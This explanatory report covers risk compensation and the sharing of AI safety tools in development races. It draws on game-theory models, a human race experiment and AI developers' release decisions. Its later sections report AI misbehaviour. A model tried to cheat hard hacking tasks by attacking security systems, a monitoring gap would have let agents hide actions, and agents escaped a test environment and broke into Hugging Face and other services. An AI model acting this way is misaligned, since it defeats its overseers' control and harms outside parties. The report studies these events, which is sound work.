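The gift helps only in the third row, where the laggard was already taking risks. In the second and fourth rows, the laggard was holding back, and the gift makes it dangerous. A giver would therefore want to know whether the laggard is already deploying systems it doesn't understand, which is easier to observe than its hostility.

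Helping the hostile laggard in the third row catch up would do more good than the tool. With the leader's knowledge, it could deploy the same capability at a 1% risk per attempt, and the chance of disaster would fall from 30% to 5%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a close race can be safer than one with a capable but frustrated laggard. They don't recommend closing gaps as a general policy, because a laggard too weak to gamble becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. They suspect reducing enmity is often better.

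When both states get the tool, the leader can respond too. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and the total risk of disaster over the race is about 4%. If the tool cuts the 22% to 18%, the leader deploys its weaker version and the total rises to about 9%. At 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately and the total is 17%. Even a cut to 6% leaves the total slightly above 6%, which is higher than before anyone had the tool.

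The paper therefore suggests sometimes waiting to share safety research until it can substantially reduce the danger. The improvement must be larger when enmity is low, because friendlier rivals start out more cautious and so have more room to become less careful.

### Decisive races and help for the leader

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest score, capability minus precautions, always wins. Here luck matters too, and a state with score $k_1$ beats a rival with score $k_2$ with probability

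$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-m(k_1-k_2)]}$$

The constant $m$ is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when $m$ is 1 and a 99% chance when $m$ is 10. States usually take more risk in a decisive race, where a small cut in precautions can secure victory, than in an indecisive one, where it adds danger for little advantage.

Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. States can relax if they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners to get ahead if they learn they are close. In the paper's main example, open information is safer than secrecy until decisiveness ($m$) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. An exchange of safety tools that reveals capabilities may therefore be safer early in a technology's development than in the last stage of a race.

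Secrecy about Soviet missiles helped drive an American buildup in the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues could have picked other episodes, so their paper's four historical cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

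In the paper's basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. The paper then counts the loser's precautions too, which would matter if a lagging developer ran dangerous tests. With enmity at 0.9 and no state knowing its own capability, each state takes 45% fewer precautions when both sides' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count. Each state now gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it relies more on the other's.

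When states know only their own capability, the effect depends on how strong they are. Weak competitors become more careful in some cases, because their choices now matter even if they lose. Moderately strong competitors become the most dangerous, and they are also likely to win. In a forum post about the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager therefore suggest that, when losers can cause disasters, policymakers focus on the most capable actors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

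That advice suits a quick safety test better than a tool that makes failures milder, because such a tool can lead the leader to drop its precautions. The advice also fits poorly with a frustrated laggard, or with the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The forum post itself warns against relying too heavily on any single model.

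### A bargain between leader and laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, considers a bargain between two states trying to develop "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The laggard stops its research. In exchange, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

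Under the deal, the leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents because only the leader is trying untested designs. No outside authority has to enforce the deal as long as each side prefers it to the race that would follow a breach.

In the paper's main numerical case, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each advance by the leader has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner then gains 1 per period forever, and the loser loses 4. Research costs 1 per period, and the accidents it causes cost each state 0.25 on average. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, which the states split if both have it. They discount the future by 5% per period. Calculating the value of each choice from these assumptions gives:

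| Leader's head start, in discoveries | Laggard: accept the bargain | Laggard: race | Leader: share after a discovery | Leader: keep it and race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Bargain holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Leader stops sharing |

With a head start of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a head start of three, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries. Both accept the deal only when the head start is two. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 instead of 4, no head start works, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share its discoveries to avoid one.

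The gap between leader and laggard doesn't always have to be in a middle range. A laggard that is far enough behind may drop out without a deal when individual discoveries are worth little, but both sides race regardless of the gap when discoveries are worth a great deal.

Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing technology works. While the leader pays, its lead grows until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard expects this, so it resumes racing before the payments end, and a leader who expects that may never start paying. A single large payment is no better, since the laggard can take the money and race. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

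The bargain can sometimes hold when one side isn't monitored. In one extension, the laggard can do research secretly, but an accident exposes the research. The laggard may still comply if the breakthrough is far off or if accidents are likely or damaging. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares discoveries on a fixed schedule. That deal can fail through bad luck if the leader runs out of discoveries to share. Neither extension removes monitoring of both sides, and Stafford and Trager expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

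One historical example of a gift with conditions is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the early American and Soviet draft, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, which looks like capability spillover. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Security guarantees mattered too, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint was due to the promised technology.

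### A safety tool in return for a speed limit

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares useful technology in general, and the laggard abandons research in return. A leader could instead share a safety tool on the condition that the laggard limits its speed, which is a smaller concession than abandoning research. The earlier example of two racing developers shows what this condition could add. Both start at a speed of 1, and the gift raises the rival's safety knowledge from 2 to 8.

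| Case | Giver wins and survives | Rival wins and survives | Both survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 18% | 18% | 37% |
| Gift, and both keep to the old speed | 27% | 27% | 54% |
| Gift, and the rival secretly speeds up | 13% | 32% | 45% |
| Gift, and both speed up | 12% | 25% | 37% |

Both developers gain from the deal if they keep it. The giver has no reason to break it, because 1 is still its best speed if the rival stays at 1. The rival does better by cheating secretly, but worse if the giver finds out and speeds up in response. It would keep the promise if it thought the giver had at least a 69% chance of catching it in time. The condition therefore raises the chance of survival by 17 percentage points, but only if monitoring is fairly good.

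The main objection to conditional gifts is that the giver can't take back a tool once the rival understands it. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, a laggard that cheats loses access to all future discoveries. A giver that hands over a safety method all at once has nothing left to withhold, so its only remaining threat is to race, which also endangers the giver.

A developer could keep more leverage by sharing a safety tool in instalments, such as regular updates to a test as models change. It could also run the test as a service and withdraw access if the rival broke an agreed limit on its pace of development. The rival would then have to show its unreleased models to a competitor, and might suspect a trap, as Pakistani officials did when they worried that American nuclear locks contained hidden switches. Withdrawing a safety service from a rival that has started racing would make the race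 more dangerous, so the rival may not believe the threat.

A safety tool can weaken the bargain it is meant to support. In the numerical case with a head start of two, suppose the leader first gives the laggard a tool that halves the accident costs of the laggard's research. The leader then has less to fear from a race, so the value of keeping its next discovery rises from 26.0 to 27.3, above the 26.8 it gets from sharing. The bargain fails and the laggard resumes research. Expected accident costs per period rise by half, because two states are now doing research instead of one. The values of keeping and sharing were already close before the gift, so the result won't hold in every case. Fewer accidents would also make secret research harder to detect.

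A rival may also accept the tool and race anyway because the promised limit was never credible. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a voluntary pledge on speed doesn't hold.

### Proposals for the United States and China

Recent proposals differ on whether safety help should come with conditions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours exchanging testing methods and techniques for controlling models. It endorses "parallel" action, an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither country makes its testing or restraint depend on a concession from the other. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) similarly argues that existential risks shouldn't become bargaining chips, and notes Beijing's concern that safety talks could be used to contain China.

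The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects a trade in which the United States would relax its chip export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Chips are much more dangerous to offer than a safety test because they directly speed up the recipient's AI development. The objection doesn't easily apply to a tool with little capability spillover.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants a conditional agreement on pacing, but would use the threat of trade restrictions to get it. He argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. That is a serious problem for Stafford and Trager's bargain, which fixes the gap and guarantees the leader's victory. A speed limit that let the laggard catch up might be easier to accept. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for instance, the leader waits while the follower keeps racing.

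A laggard that sees little danger might not accept conditions in exchange for a safety tool. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies think self-improving AI is a long way off and are trying to move faster to close the gap with American models. A safety tool aimed at a danger they consider remote would give them little reason to slow down. Chan sees more concern in China about cyberattacks, so a tool for preventing those might be worth more in a negotiation.

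Other proposals would share safety work to build trust, without requiring anything in return. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sharing safety and security research as one way to make a national AI project less focused on racing. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in September 2026 that the two governments discuss pacing and jointly declare the latest alignment research a public good. Publishing the research would spread it quickly, but neither government could then withhold it if the other sped up.

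The two governments have so far agreed to less than this. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, they plan further talks and a way to notify each other of dangerous incidents, and experts don't expect technological cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel there that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the gap may be too small for China to prefer a bargain.

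Safety tools might not always come from the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that future breakthroughs in testing and safety could come from China, and thinks both countries would gain from sharing them. A laggard with a valuable safety tool could offer it to the leader in return for slower development. This would help the leader make the most capable systems safer and give the laggard time to catch up.

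## An experiment that varied the danger of racing

So far, the predictions about races have come from equations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paid people to race each other and varied how dangerous it was to hurry. If people use added safety to go faster, they should choose the risky option more often when it is less dangerous.

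### The game

The analysis covers 338 people whom the researchers recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round:

| Player's choice | Payment if rival chooses Safe | Payment if rival chooses Unsafe |
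|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, for example, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers always kept their round payments.

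Lowering the cap is like giving both players a safety tool, because the same choices become less likely to end in a setback. But each pair had the same cap throughout the race, so nobody received protection partway through or knew what racing without it was like. Both players also had the same cap, so the experiment didn't test what happens when only one gets help. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm the rival and the public. Players had no safety work to cut back, so any response to the cap had to be risk compensation rather than crowding out.

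### What it paid to do

Two players who always choose Safe will tie, so over nine rounds each expects 50 + 9 = 59 units. Two who always choose Unsafe also tie, but each has 50 + 18 = 68 units at risk. If the cap is $m$, each expects $68(1-m)$ units.

| Cap | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
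| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

If Safe and Unsafe were the only two strategies, a player under the 10% cap would do better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival chose. Under the higher caps, a player would do best to match the rival, and both would be far better off if they both chose Safe than if they both chose Unsafe.

Players could also mix their choices, which makes constant Safe play hard to sustain. If the rival always chooses Safe, a player can win by half a step with one Unsafe round. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, this earns about 99 units on average, with only a 10% risk of a setback. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player under the same cap can do better by losing on purpose. A player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind and earns about 17 units with no risk of a setback, compared with 7 for always choosing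 Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed these two fixed strategies along with two that copy the rival's last move, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe. Constant Unsafe play is an equilibrium with a cap of 10% or 60%, while at 90% the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the shares of Unsafe play that the model predicts at its main setting as 99.2% with a 10% cap, 98.0% with a 60% cap and 1.9% with a 90% cap. Cutting the cap from 90% to 60% should therefore raise a typical winner's risk from about 2% to 59%.

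### What people did

| Cap | Players | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Winner's risk at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but they found no significant difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict how often those people chose Unsafe, but this prediction failed too.

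If players under the 60% cap had behaved like those under the 90% cap, the winner's risk in the last column would have been 33.8%. It was 33.5%, so the offset share is about −2%. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, so their true risks were somewhat higher than these figures. The offset share could have reached about 155% if everyone under the 60% cap had always chosen Unsafe.

The estimate is imprecise. The reported test implies a margin of about 6 percentage points either way on the difference in Unsafe play, which corresponds to offset shares from roughly −20% to 20%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the test treats the two players in a pair as independent even though they reacted to each other. The researchers also ran the two caps on different dates, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with an offset share near 100% in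 this game.

There is a hint of risk compensation under the 10% cap, where players chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often than under the 60% cap. The offset share is only about 3% because each Unsafe choice carried so little danger. The share couldn't have exceeded 16% even if everyone had always chosen Unsafe, so the change in behaviour is more informative here than the offset share.

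Players chose Unsafe more often under the 10% cap than under the 60% cap, but this difference may not be real. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap after seeing their first results, so the comparison is exploratory. They recruited the 10% group later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The simple difference between the groups is barely significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). It is not significant in an analysis of the later rounds that adjusts for nationality and other characteristics and accounts for paired players influencing each other. In that analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 20% higher under the 10% cap, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 81% higher. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the group averages and the regression both show that Unsafe play was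 most common under the 10% cap.

### How players reacted to each other

The players seem to have responded more to each other than to the cap. In one exploratory analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival's Safe move would have a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. If copying explained the whole difference, a safety tool that initially made both players 4 percentage points more likely to choose Unsafe would eventually raise Unsafe play by 5 points, because each player would react to the other.

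Players may react less strongly to their rival's last move than this suggests. Some pairs settled into mostly Unsafe play and others into mostly Safe play. In the preregistered regression, which accounts for each pair's overall tendency, the link between a player's choice and the rival's last move is less than half as strong as in the comparable exploratory model and is not quite statistically significant. But the pairs could have developed those tendencies by copying each other earlier, so the weaker link doesn't show that players ignored their rivals.

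The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that excluded first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players get ahead partly by choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of their position from their existing habits. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to theories in which players who are behind take more risks.

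### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI models play the game against copies of themselves. The table compares the models' Unsafe choices with people's and gives the offset share for a cut in the cap from 90% to 60%, calculated as before.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% cap | Unsafe at 60% cap | Unsafe at 90% cap | Offset share, 90% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
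| People | 64% | 56% | 56% | −2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% | −25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% | 26% |

All three Gemini models took more risk when the cap was lower, while the two OpenAI models showed no consistent response. Claude Opus 5 reacted most strongly, choosing Unsafe almost every time at a 10% cap and almost never at 90%. Cutting its cap from 90% to 10% would therefore raise its risk from nearly zero to about 10%. Trammell's lone developer behaves similarly when it builds nothing until a safety tool makes building worthwhile.

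Each percentage for an AI model in the table comes from only ten races, and some models may not have understood the game. In a test by Pham and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race. Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive rather than a cautious one raised its Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the results depend so heavily on instructions, they are weak evidence of how the companies that built these models would respond to a safety tool.

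### Experiments on climate protection

Climate researchers have studied a similar problem with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They worry that people who expect this protection will do less to cut emissions, a form of crowding out. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, let participants in a large online experiment earn money and observed what they did with it. Learning about geoengineering had no significant effect on their choices, and further tests gave evidence against a meaningfully large one. Unlike rival AI developers, however, the participants were not competing with anyone.

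Cherry and colleagues designed an experiment in which group members choose both how much to cut emissions and whether to use geoengineering. They point out that someone who expects another member to use geoengineering might sensibly cut emissions either more or less. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster, with one player acting as the policymaker. As the title indicates, expecting others to reduce their effort can itself be harmful. An AI developer could likewise do harm by withholding a useful safety tool from a rival because it overestimated how much the rival would compensate.

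### A direct test

The closest precedent for a direct test may be *Risk Compensation Experiment*, a registered study that randomly selects half of its participants to wear certified masks. A race experiment could randomise protection similarly. All pairs would start under the same rules. Partway through, one player, both or neither would receive a tool that halves the danger of further Unsafe choices. These groups should all play on the same days, so that differences in recruitment can't be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The offset share would have to count disasters caused by either player, because a player without the tool may speed up in response to a rival who has it.

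Some participants would race alone against a clock for a similar reward, to find out whether rivalry increases the offset. The experimenters could also give a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start, so that they could compare gifts to leaders and laggards without worrying that the leaders had got ahead by being reckless. In some pairs, a disaster should wipe out both players' earnings, to test whether people compensate more when part of the harm falls on someone else.

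Players would need several speeds, because a choice between Safe and Unsafe leaves those who already take risks little room to respond. They should also be able to pay for their own precautions, so that the experimenters could tell crowding out from risk compensation. Some players would get the tool without being told, as in a blinded medical trial, and their results would help show what the tool does when people don't react to it.

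Such a test would need many more players than the original because people varied so much. Detecting a 5-point change in Unsafe play would take at least 330 players in each group, and more to allow for players in a pair influencing each other. If the tool halved the danger and players chose Unsafe 56% of the time without it, a 5-point increase would mean an offset share of about 9%. A smaller version with people who decide when AI companies release their models could check whether they respond like the online volunteers, although a £2 prize would reproduce little of the pressure of their jobs.

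## What AI developers did when their safety methods improved

Experiments with volunteers playing for £2 can show whether people trade safety for speed in a game. AI companies' actual decisions are better evidence of what those companies would do, but they are much harder to interpret because developers don't receive safety methods at random, and several other things usually change in the same month.

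### Training on human feedback

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on human judgements. A person watched two short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices, then rewarded the system for behaviour that the model predicted people would prefer. After about 900 choices, a simulated figure had learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

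Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He wanted a working version so that people could see where it failed and move on to harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work is too difficult for people to judge without help.

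OpenAI used human feedback to train its language model GPT-3 and published the result, InstructGPT, in 2022. It presented InstructGPT as a way to make models follow their users' intentions. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Human feedback soon became a standard part of training for leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

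A method that makes a small model more popular than one over a hundred times its size clearly helps developers sell AI. A critic in the comments on Christiano's post argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. The critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra \$10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

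Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. It was easy to use, OpenAI had designed it for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought a chatbot that had only learned to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. He was also sure that somebody would have adopted human feedback eventually. His "wild guess" was that his own work on it and on early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

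Christiano also doubted that holding the method back would have gained much time. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would then have grown faster from a lower starting point. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have nearly dangerous systems, so he values a delay in the early years less than one near the end.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between \$200 billion and \$500 billion. The critic's \$10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that. Much of the disagreement is about how much particular events change the history of a technology. Christiano objected that if every event of this kind had so large an effect, the effects would add up to many times the total. The InstructGPT result compares human feedback with no such training, so it doesn't test Christiano's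 claim that a simpler kind of training would have worked nearly as well.

### Spillover or risk compensation

Nearly all of that argument is about capability spillover. Human feedback made the product better, and the better product attracted users and money regardless of what OpenAI thought about the danger. It would be risk compensation only if OpenAI had been holding a model back out of caution and then released it, or opened it to more people, because human feedback had made it behave better.

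OpenAI's announcements contain some evidence that developers widen access to their models when their safety methods improve. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 with a waiting list. When it dropped the list in November 2021, it said that progress with safeguards had made this possible, and it listed its early instruction-following models among the improvements. When it announced ChatGPT a year later, it credited human feedback with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful answers.

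Companies like to present a commercial launch as the result of safety work, so these statements are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI was also already selling access to GPT-3 while it had the waiting list, so its caution had limited how many people used the model but had not stopped its release. If human feedback led to risk compensation here, it did so mainly through wider use.

Christiano addressed a related worry, that human feedback hides a model's problems and gives developers a false sense of security. He replied that researchers can still train models without it when they want to study the problems. He also thought it too optimistic to expect developers who lacked the method to look for deeper solutions, since they would probably just adopt it later or find another quick fix.

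A company could measure the spillover by offering the same underlying model in two versions, one trained on human ratings and one trained only on good examples, with equal access and the same release date. If the version trained on human ratings got more use, the difference would come from the product. Measuring risk compensation would require access to internal plans. The clearest sign would be a written decision to withhold a finished model for safety reasons, followed by a decision to release it that cited the new method.

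Developers sometimes delay a release to work on safety. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. A faster safety method could have allowed an earlier release even if it added nothing to the model's abilities. Safety methods with no commercial appeal, such as defences against theft, offer another test. If developers regularly released stronger models soon after improving these defences, spillover from safety work into capabilities would be an unlikely explanation.

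### A fixed ceiling on risk

Several developers now have rules that allow a model's release once its safeguards are good enough. Such a rule can permit risk compensation. Suppose a company accepts a 1% risk of a serious disaster from each release, and the risk is proportional to the model's capability. A model with a capability of 1 reaches that limit. If the company then acquires a tool that halves the risk per unit of capability, the rule allows it to double capability, which returns the risk to 1%.

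| Company's response to the tool | Capability | Risk per release | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 1 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Uses half of the new room | 1.5 | 0.75% | 50% |
| Uses all of it | 2 | 1% | 100% |
| Uses all of it, but the tool really cuts risk by only a quarter | 2 | 1.5% | 300% |

If risk rose with the square of capability, a capability increase of only 41% would return the risk to 1%. The offset share therefore depends on how much of the allowance the company uses, not on how quickly stronger models become dangerous. The public may still benefit, since it gets a more useful model at the old level of risk.

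Without a risk ceiling, a developer can respond to a safety tool by accepting more risk than before. A developer already at a 1% ceiling can't do this in any single release if it measures the risk correctly, but it can release models more often. Suppose the tool halves the risk per unit of capability and also shortens safety checks, so the developer releases three models a year at 1% risk each instead of two. Its yearly risk then rises from 2% to 3%. Two releases at unchanged capability would have carried a yearly risk of 1%, so the offset share is about 200%.

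A regulator could put the whole benefit toward safety by lowering the ceiling to 0.5% as soon as the tool arrives. But developers would then have less reason to invent or adopt better tools, because a tool would never allow them to do anything new. Lowering the ceiling to 0.75% would split the benefit between safety and capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main document on severe risks, sets no such percentage. If a model reaches the High level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, the same condition applies during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The company therefore decides how much risk is acceptable each time it judges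 a model. It could become stricter as safety methods improve, or more lenient as competitors catch up, without changing the framework.

### Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which adds protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models were dangerous enough to need these protections. It couldn't rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it applied them as a precaution.

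One of the protections is a set of classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for dangerous material. In tests that Anthropic published earlier in 2025, a prototype cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) from 86% to 4.4%, using about 24% more computing power. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. By the formula used for HIV drugs, the total danger from jailbreaks would return to its old level only if successful ones became about 20 times as harmful or as common. That is a large margin for most kinds of misuse, but it may not be for weapons, because earlier models gave so little help with them that a twentyfold increase is conceivable.

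The protections probably let Anthropic release a more capable model sooner. Without them, its policy at the time would have required it to delay the release or find better evidence that the model fell short of the danger level. But Anthropic also applied the stricter standard before it was sure that its policy required it, which is more caution than a company would show if it wanted to take all the risk it was allowed.

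In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Nothing suggests that a better safety tool prompted the change, and the condition about competitors suggests that rivalry did. If the models of AI races are right, Anthropic also has less caution left to give up when it receives a safety tool.

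Anthropic has also committed to delaying highly capable models until its efforts to reduce risk match a competitor's. This reverses the usual worry about giving safety tools to rivals, because if a competitor used a new tool to become safer, Anthropic would have to meet a higher standard before releasing its own model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra and then sped up again within a month. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the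 company needed a little longer to release the model safely, "but hopefully not too long" (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*).

OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities were a safety tool that contributed to this delay, because the company acted on the results. Its own Preparedness Framework also required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. Without that rule, the tests might have led only to a warning in the model's documentation.

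On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra its first Critical model and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. It launched the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, and limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

In one published set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8. If each request that gets through Astra's refusals is more than 4.8 times as harmful as one that gets through Sol's, the danger from this route has increased. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of those harms. It also has other layers of protection behind the refusals, so the actual threshold may be higher than 4.8.

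In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These results cover the models' own misbehaviour, not misuse by criminals, and OpenAI switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to get them.

In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls the model a "generational leap". OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". But as with Claude Mythos Preview, better behaviour doesn't show that the total risk fell.

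An offset share for Astra would depend on what OpenAI would have done without the new safeguards. If OpenAI would have followed its rule and not released the model, the safeguards made the remaining danger possible by allowing the release, as in the dangerous valley. If it would have launched anyway under pressure from competitors, the safeguards only reduced the danger. The August delay makes it more likely that OpenAI would have waited, at least for a while.

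The safeguards might also be weaker than OpenAI believed. One of them monitors a model's written reasoning, but Astra appears to do less of its thinking in writing than earlier models, according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that would have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that relaxes because it trusts a monitor with a gap like this falls in the last row of the table on risk ceilings.

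### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI also interrupted its training of new models twice. In July, during a cybersecurity test, some of its AI agents escaped from a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, of the latest models it meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's account of 18 August, attributes the pause to the break-in and the early test results for Astra. *Pacing our model development* states that OpenAI had not paused all of its research, training or products.

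The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

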